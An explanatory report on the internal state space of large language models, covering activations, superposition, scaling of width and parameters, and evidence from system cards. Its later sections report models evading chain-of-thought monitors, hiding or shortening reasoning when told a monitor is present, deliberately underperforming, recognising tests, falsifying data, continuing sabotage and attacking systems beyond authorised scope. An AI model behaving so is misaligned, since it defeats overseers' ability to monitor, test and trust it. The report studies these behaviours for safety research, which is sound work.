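# Studying the internal state space of frontier language models as they grow by orders of magnitude

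## What is a language model's internal state space?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this calculation. The program picks a likely item, adds it to the text and runs again. Each calculation produces many intermediate numbers. An activation, or internal state, is a list of these numbers at one point in the calculation. The internal state space is the set of activations a model can produce and how that set is organised, in terms of which directions carry meaning, which states lie close together, and how states change.

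A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the finished model runs, but the model computes new activations for every text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the parameters to a perfect map of a brain and the activations to electrodes on every neuron, and adds that having both does not amount to an explanation. Researchers study activations because they must contain whatever the model has inferred about a text partway through its calculation. Models keep growing. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has about 70 million parameters, while Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion, some 40,000 times as many. Deciding whether to study the state spaces of such models at each step up in size first requires knowing what a state space is.

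### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. To process the text "Paris is the capital of", a transformer first needs a tokenizer to split it into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and retrieves a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. If each word is one token, the text now has five positions with one vector at each.

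The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information between positions, so that the vector at "capital" can take in something from "Paris". It works in one direction only, and the vector at "Paris" never receives anything from "capital". A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. If d were 3 and the vector at some position were (1, 0, 2), attention might add (0, 3, −1) and the feed-forward block (1, 0, 0), leaving (2, 3, 1). Writing h₀ for the embedding, a for what attention adds and m for what the feed-forward block adds, the state after two layers is

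h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

and so on up the stack. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) This running total is the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab, a university research group, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

At the start, the vector at the last position encodes little more than the word "of". After the final layer, the model multiplies that vector by one more fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary entry. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a competent model gives "France" one of the highest.

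The state at one layer and one position is a point in d-dimensional space, so the full state of a pass through the model consists of layers × positions × d numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. That makes 2,064,384 numbers per position and 10,321,920 for the five-token sentence. A page of 3,000 characters is about 760 tokens at the paper's average of 3.94 characters per token for English, which makes about 1.6 billion numbers. Pythia-70m has 6 layers and a width of 512, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), so its state for the same five tokens has 15,360 numbers. These counts take one reading after each layer. Also recording the vector between attention and the feed-forward block would double them.

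The state can vary less freely than the totals suggest, because the text and the parameters together determine every number. Before the first layer of Llama 3, the vector depends only on the current token. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a figure of 128,000 entries for the vocabulary, so at that stage the state can be at only 128,000 points in the 16,384-dimensional space. By the last layer it can differ for every text, and there are about 3.4 × 10²⁵ possible five-token inputs. The state space is the set of points the state can reach, and most of the surrounding space may be empty.

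Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 experts for each token, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the layer adds a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the residual stream, just as an ordinary layer adds its output. The state at a position is still a vector of d numbers. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding width, which makes parameter count a poor guide to the size of a state space. Between the first and second versions of Solar Open, they raised the number of experts from 128 to 320 but kept the width at 4,096,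 according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Some recent designs also depart from the plain running total. In the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the residual stream at each position consists of four vectors of 7,168 numbers, which each layer combines into one before processing it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that each layer in Kimi K3 can draw on some earlier layers more than others, whereas an ordinary transformer sums them all equally. For such models, multiplying layers, positions and width counts what goes into the layers but can miss part of what the model carries between them.

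### Features, neurons and superposition

People can't directly interpret a point in 16,384 dimensions, so researchers look for features, which are properties or concepts that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space. For example, in a two-dimensional space where the horizontal axis represents gender and the vertical axis represents royalty, "man" could be at (1, 0), "woman" at (−1, 0), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (−1, 1). Then king − man + woman gives (−1, 1), which is "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites similar arithmetic in real word embeddings as one reason to think of features as directions. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the state onto its direction. The projection onto the royalty axis is 1 for "king" and 0 for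 "man".

The directions need not line up with the axes. In the residual stream, the axes have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the parameters to match, and get the same outputs. The axes do matter inside a feed-forward block. The block expands the vector into a longer list, with 53,248 numbers per layer in the largest Llama 3 model, and applies a nonlinear function to the entries. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the function acts on each entry separately, each entry is a distinct unit, called a neuron.

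Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A model would be fairly easy to read if every neuron matched one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotating the feature directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic. Suppose one neuron represents "mentions a dog" and another represents "is in French", and both feature directions are then turned by 45 degrees. Each feature now moves both neurons by 0.71, though one of the features moves the second neuron down instead of up. Both neurons have become polysemantic, but the two directions are still at right angles, and turning them back fully recovers both features.

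Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has coordinates by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting the state onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the readout is exactly right. If two features are present at strength 1, the readout for each is ½ instead of 1. If all three are present equally, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one with no features. This works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

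Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were usually present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features were sparse. Researchers disagree about how far language models do the same. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of features that researchers have extracted from one Claude model as direct evidence of superposition, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes it as a hypothesis.

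### Four questions about a state space

Researchers can ask how many dimensions the states use, what the states represent, what shape the representations form, and how the state moves as the model processes text. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

A model's width is only an upper limit on the number of dimensions its states use. If every state of a three-coordinate model lay on a tabletop, two numbers would locate any of them, and the effective dimension would be two. The number of features can be larger or smaller than the effective dimension. Under superposition, the tabletop might hold three features, as in the fan.

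Internal states can represent a wide range of things. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists examples from earlier work, including the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and the fact that the model is being evaluated.

A model's representations of related things often form a geometric shape. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, shows the days of the week and the months of the year as loops and the years of history as a smooth curve. A loop takes up two dimensions, but one number, the position along it, is enough to identify a day. No straight direction can represent "later in the week" all the way around the loop, because Sunday lies next to Monday. Shape and content need separate study, because the loops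 of days and months have the same dimension and general form but represent different things.

A transformer's internal state changes in two ways. The vector at one position changes from layer to layer, as when the state at "of" starts out encoding that word and ends up favouring "France". The state at a given layer also changes from one token to the next along the text. Barez and colleagues recall that Jeffrey Elman traced this second kind of path in 1991, before transformers existed. He followed a small network's internal state through the successive words of a sentence using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

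### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a researcher records a model's states at one layer for a thousand texts, half of them French, and trains a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the French texts from those states. If the probe succeeds, the states correlate with the language and carry information about it. However, later layers may never use that information, so the probe's success does little to explain why the model behaves as it does.

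A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a feature. Shi and colleagues give an example with a single dimension, in which one feature pushes the state to +1 and another pushes it to −1. If each feature occurs independently in one text in a hundred, the best linear readout captures only half of the variation in either feature, while a readout with a ReLU captures 99 per cent. A researcher who tried only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the model hardly represents either feature.

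Finding out whether a state matters requires a causal test, in which researchers change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. One common test copies a state from one text to another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", saves the state at "Rome" from an intermediate layer, and inserts it at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of". If the model's answer switches from France to Italy, the copied state carried the city's identity in a form that later layers use.

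Goodfire ran a test of this kind on a much simpler network, one that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network's states for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the state along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the images became garbled, and in places the car jumped to a different part of the hill. The test supported the interpretation that the curve represents the car's position. It also showed that an edit can push a network into states it never normally produces, and its behaviour in those states is poor evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

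A model may represent a concept in more places than researchers have found. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, yet could change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing another part. In other cases, switching off one component led others to take over its function. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a single direction that turns refusal up or down, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

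## How much larger does the space become when a model grows tenfold?

A tenfold increase in parameters can double a model's width or leave it unchanged, depending on where the developers put the new parameters. Outsiders can't be sure that models grow tenfold from one generation to the next, because the companies with the strongest models keep the models' sizes secret.

### How large the largest models are

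Developers who release a model's parameters for download also reveal how many there are. For a mixture-of-experts model, they usually give both the total and the number of active parameters, those that process any given token. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 753 billion total and about 40 billion active for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

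OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their main models, so every figure is an estimate. The usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, is 1.8 trillion. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn repeats it in *GPT-6 Exposed* (2026), next to a leaker's claim that GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* cites industry estimates from the Financial Times of about 8 trillion for Claude Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for Claude Fable 5.

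Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so the estimates of 8 trillion and 5 trillion can't both be right. The OpenAI rumours also conflict. The Wallstreetcn article, which came from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, attributed the 10 trillion parameters to Astra and described a model codenamed Doug as later and larger. Xinzhiyuan had changed its account by the end of that month. ifeng's *ChatGPT's New Model Bel Said to Have Finished Pretraining* (2026) describes Doug as the base of Astra and attributes the 10 trillion parameters to Doug's successor, Bel.

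Outsiders can also estimate a model's undisclosed size from its hardware or from how well it answers factual questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, because a model of that size would suit the memory of the Google chips it probably runs on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead uses 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research put storage capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li fitted a straight line to open models' scores against the logarithm of their size, then used it to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its score.

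The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then reported, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that the scoring favored small models and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust that number either. Li replied that reasonable scoring choices put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and accepted that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Given this spread, the figures of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and 10 trillion for GPT-6 show little more than that both models probably have several trillion parameters.

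Even if the popular figures are right, models grow less than tenfold from one generation to the next. GPT-6 would be about 5.6 times as large as GPT-4, an increase spread over four years. Kimi K3 is 2.8 times as large as Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters. Tenfold growth is therefore closer to two large steps than to one.

TMTPost's *Ten-Trillion-Parameter Models Are Destined for a Cage* (2026) says that Alibaba's M6 had already reached 10 trillion parameters in 2021, after ten days of training on 512 chips, but judges it weaker than today's small open models. M6 was very sparse, with few of its parameters active at a time.

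### From parameters to width

In a dense transformer, meaning one without experts, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Nearly all the parameters outside the vocabulary tables belong to matrices whose sides depend on the width d. Attention typically uses four matrices of d × d numbers, which makes 4d². The feed-forward block typically expands the vector to 4d numbers and shrinks it again, using two matrices of 4d² numbers each. With L layers, the total is roughly

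N = 12·L·d².

The largest model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) has 36 layers and a width of 5,120. The formula predicts 11.32 billion parameters for it, and the actual count outside the vocabulary tables is 11.33 billion. For the largest Llama 3 model, the formula gives 406 billion and the official count is 405 billion, although that model's feed-forward blocks have a different design.

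If developers increase depth in step with width, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width d. A model with ten times the parameters is then about 2.15 times as wide (the cube root of ten) and has about 2.15 times as many layers, so its full state at one token position has about 4.6 times as many numbers. Llama 3 405B enlarged this way would have about 4 trillion parameters, 271 layers and a width of about 35,300. Real model series don't keep these proportions exactly. Between Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-12b, the parameters outside the vocabulary tables grow 9.4 times, the width 2.5 times and the depth 1.5 times.

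In mixture-of-experts models, width doesn't track parameter count. The last column of this table is the number of layers times the width, counting one vector per layer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Width | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 2,064,384 |
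| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 437,248 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 | 666,624 |

Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model but less than half the width, and its state at each position has about a third as many numbers. Moonshot added 32 layers between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 without widening the vector. Each of DeepSeek V4 Pro's four parallel vectors is the same width as Kimi K3's. If the secret models follow the same pattern, a 10-trillion-parameter model could be narrower than a dense model from 2024.

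The extra parameters still affect which states a model can reach. In each mixture-of-experts layer, Kimi K2 routes each token to 8 of 384 experts, which allows about 10¹⁶ combinations. Kimi K3 routes each token to 16 of 896, which allows about 7 × 10³³. Most of those combinations may never occur, but K3's experts can add a much wider variety of vectors to the same 7,168 coordinates.

Adding experts can also let a model store more knowledge. Li found that across mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explains 67 per cent of the variation in scores on obscure facts, while active parameter count explains 41 per cent. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could store between 5.6 and 11 trillion bits of facts. The vector at one layer and position, at 16 bits per number, has room for about 115,000 bits. The state at any moment can therefore hold only a tiny selection of what the model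 knows, and adding experts increases the knowledge that selection can come from.

### How many directions fit

A modest increase in width can create room for far more features if their directions may overlap slightly. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. When d is large, it has room for far more if the cosine for each pair can be anywhere between -ε and ε, where ε is a small number.

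To see why, pick two directions at random. The chance that their cosine exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−ε²d/2), which is tiny in a wide space. A collection of M random directions contains fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below M²·exp(−ε²d/2). As long as M is no larger than

exp(ε²d/4),

that expected number is below one, so at least one collection of M directions must have no bad pairs at all.

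With ε = 0.1 and a width of 8,192, the formula guarantees room for about 8 × 10⁸ directions. A tenfold increase in parameters that makes the model 2.15 times as wide raises the guarantee to about 10¹⁹, more than ten billion times as many. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have the same width, so the guarantee for both is about 60 million.

The result depends heavily on how much overlap the model can tolerate. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives only 167 directions at a width of 8,192, fewer than the 8,192 perpendicular directions already available. After tenfold growth it gives about 62,000, which is a real gain but far smaller than a factor of ten billion.

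These are counts of the directions that fit in the space, and a model may use very few of them. One constraint is how many features can be present together. Suppose k features are present at strength 1, in random directions, in a model of width d. Each disturbs the readout of any other feature by about 1/√d, and because the disturbances vary in sign, they partly cancel, for a total of about √(k/d). Keeping that error near 0.1 allows about 82 simultaneous features at a width of 8,192 and about 176 at 2.15 times the width. The number of features a model can read at once therefore grows only in proportion to its width, while the number it could store grows exponentially.

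The number of parameters also limits how many directions a model can specify one by one. A neuron in a feed-forward block writes to the residual stream along a direction that takes d parameters to specify. Specifying 10¹⁹ directions this way would take more than 10²³ parameters, about ten billion times as many as the largest rumoured models have. The limit is roughly N/d, the number of vectors of length d that a model's N parameters could make up. When a dense model grows tenfold, N/d rises 4.6 times. When a mixture of experts grows tenfold at constant width, N/d rises ten times, but the space has no more room for directions. Such a model might crowd more features into the same space or reuse the directions it already has, and only measurements of real models can show which.

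### Why volume worries researchers

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the volume of the internal state space researchers need to interpret "grows exponentially" as they study larger models, an instance of the curse of dimensionality. The Anthropic team saw no way to search or list such a space unless researchers could split it into independent components and understand each one separately.

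If a researcher divides each coordinate's range into ten intervals, a space with two coordinates has 100 cells, one with three has 1,000, and one with 8,192 has 10 to the power of 8,192. Multiplying the number of coordinates by 2.15 raises that exponent to about 17,600. No amount of sampling could reach more than a negligible fraction of the cells.

The argument holds for volume, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to, because volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, not with the number of parameters. By this measure, each layer's space is no bigger in Kimi K3 than in Kimi K2. Listing every state is also infeasible even for small models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ patterns, and they collected 8 billion samples. A model's states may also occupy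 only a small part of the volume.

The curse of dimensionality is a reason to look for components in models of any size. How much harder a larger model is to interpret depends on how many components it has, how they combine, and how much work it takes to find them. If a model had twice as many components and each remained understandable alone, the work might roughly double, even though the volume of the space would grow far more. Splitting the model into components would help much less if they acted differently in every combination.

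### The distance from studied models to the largest ones

To isolate the effect of size on a state space, researchers need models that differ in little else. The Pythia series controls for other differences unusually well. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes of model on the same public data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and saved 154 snapshots of every model during training. The largest has 12 billion parameters. A model with 10 trillion would be more than 800 times as large, a difference of about 2.9 orders of magnitude. Even if the series reached 32 billion, the larger model would be more than 300 times as large, a difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

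Less strictly controlled comparisons can include larger models. Biderman and colleagues list two older public series, OPT and BLOOM, whose largest models have 175 and 176 billion parameters, which would shorten the distance to a factor of about 57. But they found that neither series met all their conditions for a controlled study, and most older series offer far fewer snapshots of training.

Extrapolating over such distances is risky because some patterns appear only above a certain size. About 45 per cent of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern. If the series had ended at 1.4 billion parameters, a researcher extrapolating from it would probably have missed the pattern.

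The size of the gap also depends on which quantity the researcher extrapolates. Kimi K3 has about 230 times as many total parameters as Pythia-12b but is only 1.4 times as wide, a smaller increase in width than from Pythia-2.8b to Pythia-6.9b. If some property of the state space depends mainly on width, the controlled Pythia series nearly reaches today's largest open models, but if it depends on how much the model has learned, the gap is more than two orders of magnitude. Pythia can't show which is the case, because width and parameter count rise together in a dense series. Varying the number of experts at a fixed width would separate their effects.

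## Why would a larger model make the question more pressing?

The argument that growth makes it more urgent to study a model's internal states depends on what else changes as models grow. Larger models may represent things that smaller ones don't, so research on small models would miss them. They may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their output would see less of it. Tests of behaviour might then reveal less about how a model acts outside the tests. If findings about one generation don't hold for the next, older studies can't make up for what those tests miss.

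### New abilities and new states

Input text affects a model's output only through the model's internal states. If a large model correctly answers a question that a small one gets wrong, nearly all of the difference must arise in those states, because the last step only converts a vector into scores for each possible next token.

This doesn't show that the larger model represents new kinds of things. It may use the same method as the smaller model and make fewer errors at each step, in which case researchers could learn most of what they need to know from the smaller model. Or it may use a different method, which researchers could discover only by studying the larger model. A benchmark score goes up in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The pattern that Biderman and colleagues found only in Pythia models above a certain size can't distinguish them either, because they measured it in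 the models' answers.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, because the state passes through each layer once. If the model writes an intermediate result into the text, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there. Models have therefore had to reason through hard problems in a written chain of thought, which can be read by a person or by a second model called a monitor.

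Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey refers readers to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for details.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measurement of the same kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. A model's time horizon is usually the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

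OpenAI also tested how much a monitor can infer from a model's written reasoning. In one type of test, researchers add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. The monitor could infer less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of reasoning, some of them empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. In two others it remained, because the change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while the written reasoning contained an unrelated justification.

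Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. In one example, OpenAI asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Sol named the official in its reasoning, while Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The question needs only recall, so the example shows little about hard problems, but Astra's chain of thought didn't show where the answer came from.

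This control can let a model evade a monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do worse on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

Longer reasoning is harder to hide. OpenAI asked both models to work on a programming task while secretly solving a mathematics problem that takes Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that could see everything, including the models' actions, always detected when Astra worked on the problem. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, considers that conclusion unjustified.

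Most of these tests instructed Astra to evade the monitor, so they measure its ability to do so and provide little evidence about its tendency to. In one test that comes closer to measuring that tendency, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor reading only its written reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

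An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed similar signs. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model had to continue a session that already contained small acts of sabotage against a research project. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue the sabotage, its output was much more likely than theirs to conflict with its written reasoning.

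### What a test shows when the model recognises it

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, shows how a behavioural test can fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the state space associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

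OpenAI's models have also become more likely to recognise that they are being evaluated. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use and had Astra and Sol continue them in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

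Astra behaved better than Sol in the same tests. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In OpenAI's simulation, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days for its work.

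OpenAI checked whether the models' recognition that they were being evaluated could explain the improvement in its simulation. After it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That is some evidence of a real improvement. But the check misses recognition that a model doesn't write down, and *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports that Mythos Preview internally represented being evaluated in about 29 per cent of test sessions without mentioning it.

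When a model can recognise a simulation, its bad behaviour is also harder to interpret. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in some of them Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. In its written reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly judged to be fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. AISI noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds.

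### Do findings carry over to the next generation?

Some findings about OpenAI's models held for less than two months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, and Astra came out on 3 September. A team that had tested a monitor for deliberate errors on Sol would have expected it to catch nearly all of Astra's, but it caught about one in ten.

Other findings held. Neither model could hide long mathematical reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see a model's actions still did much better than those that saw only its written reasoning.

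All these findings concern text and behaviour, so they don't show whether a direction found in one model's state space has a counterpart in the next model's. If it does, researchers could reuse much of their earlier work even when behavioural tests stop working.

### Size or training?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. OpenAI keeps the sizes of Sol and Astra secret, and it changed much else between them. The system card mentions a different mix of pretraining data and changes to grading in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour receives a good grade.

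Some of the evidence points to training as a cause. Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, when a model's size normally stays fixed, so a difference in size can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. A model of any size might also learn to write the shorter chains of reasoning that account for most of the fall in monitorability.

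Unwritten reasoning has a more direct link to size, because every added layer gives the model another step before it must produce a token. Kimi K3, for example, has about 50% more layers than Kimi K2. Size and training may also work together, since reinforcement learning could teach a deeper model to use its extra steps. OpenAI found that greater control over the chain of thought was associated with greater ability to work without one, which is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it.

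A design change could have the same effect without adding parameters. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes the model's state through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but architecture could still explain the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes.

The cause affects which models researchers should study. If the training method is responsible, they could apply the same training to a small model and study the effect with less compute. If depth is responsible, adding experts without adding layers should make little difference, even when it multiplies the parameter count. If the effect needs both large size and the new training, researchers can study it only in the largest models. The public evidence supports closer study of each new generation, but it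 doesn't yet show that the size of the jump is the cause.

### Four objections

One objection is that developers can learn what they need from a model's behaviour, and the evidence for this has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. An earlier security incident involving the company Hugging Face prompted the test. Sol exceeded its scope 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also expects the most destructive actions to be visible without access to a model's reasoning.

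AISI's exercises, however, show how much such a result depends on the test. Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. Anthropic's models had also acted outside the set limits in cybersecurity evaluations. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

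The objection is weakest where bad behaviour looks like an honest mistake. A model that deliberately does poor safety research may produce the same work as one that lacks the ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on programming tasks and avoid detection, the first stage of its production monitoring flagged 2.1 per cent of the cases, even though it had access to both the actions and the reasoning. Internal states might distinguish deliberate failure from inability, though researchers would have to show that they do.

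A second objection is that a complete account of a large model is unattainable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, now largely agrees. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of the complexity to give robust guarantees. Introducing the interview, Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

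Partial knowledge can still be useful. Lindsey's team needed only one direction in Sonnet 4.5 to discover that the tests had stopped measuring alignment. The objection does rule out using the research to certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because searching part of a state space can't show that the rest contains none.

Developers may also replace a model before anyone understands it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair on 9 November. A year-long study begun with Mythos Preview would not have finished by then.

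This is a strong objection to studies that catalogue one model in detail. It is weaker against work on methods, which researchers can reuse on the next model, and against comparisons between generations, which need measurements of both the old model and the new one. Frequent releases also make such comparisons easier if the models differ in only a few known ways. Developers know what those differences are, but outsiders rarely do.

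The last objection is that understanding how models work could help developers build more powerful ones sooner. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one commenter suggests that open-ended curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until recently, and hesitates to encourage more of it even among safety researchers. Another replies that deep learning advanced because researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable performance. If so, understanding contributed less to progress than the objection assumes.

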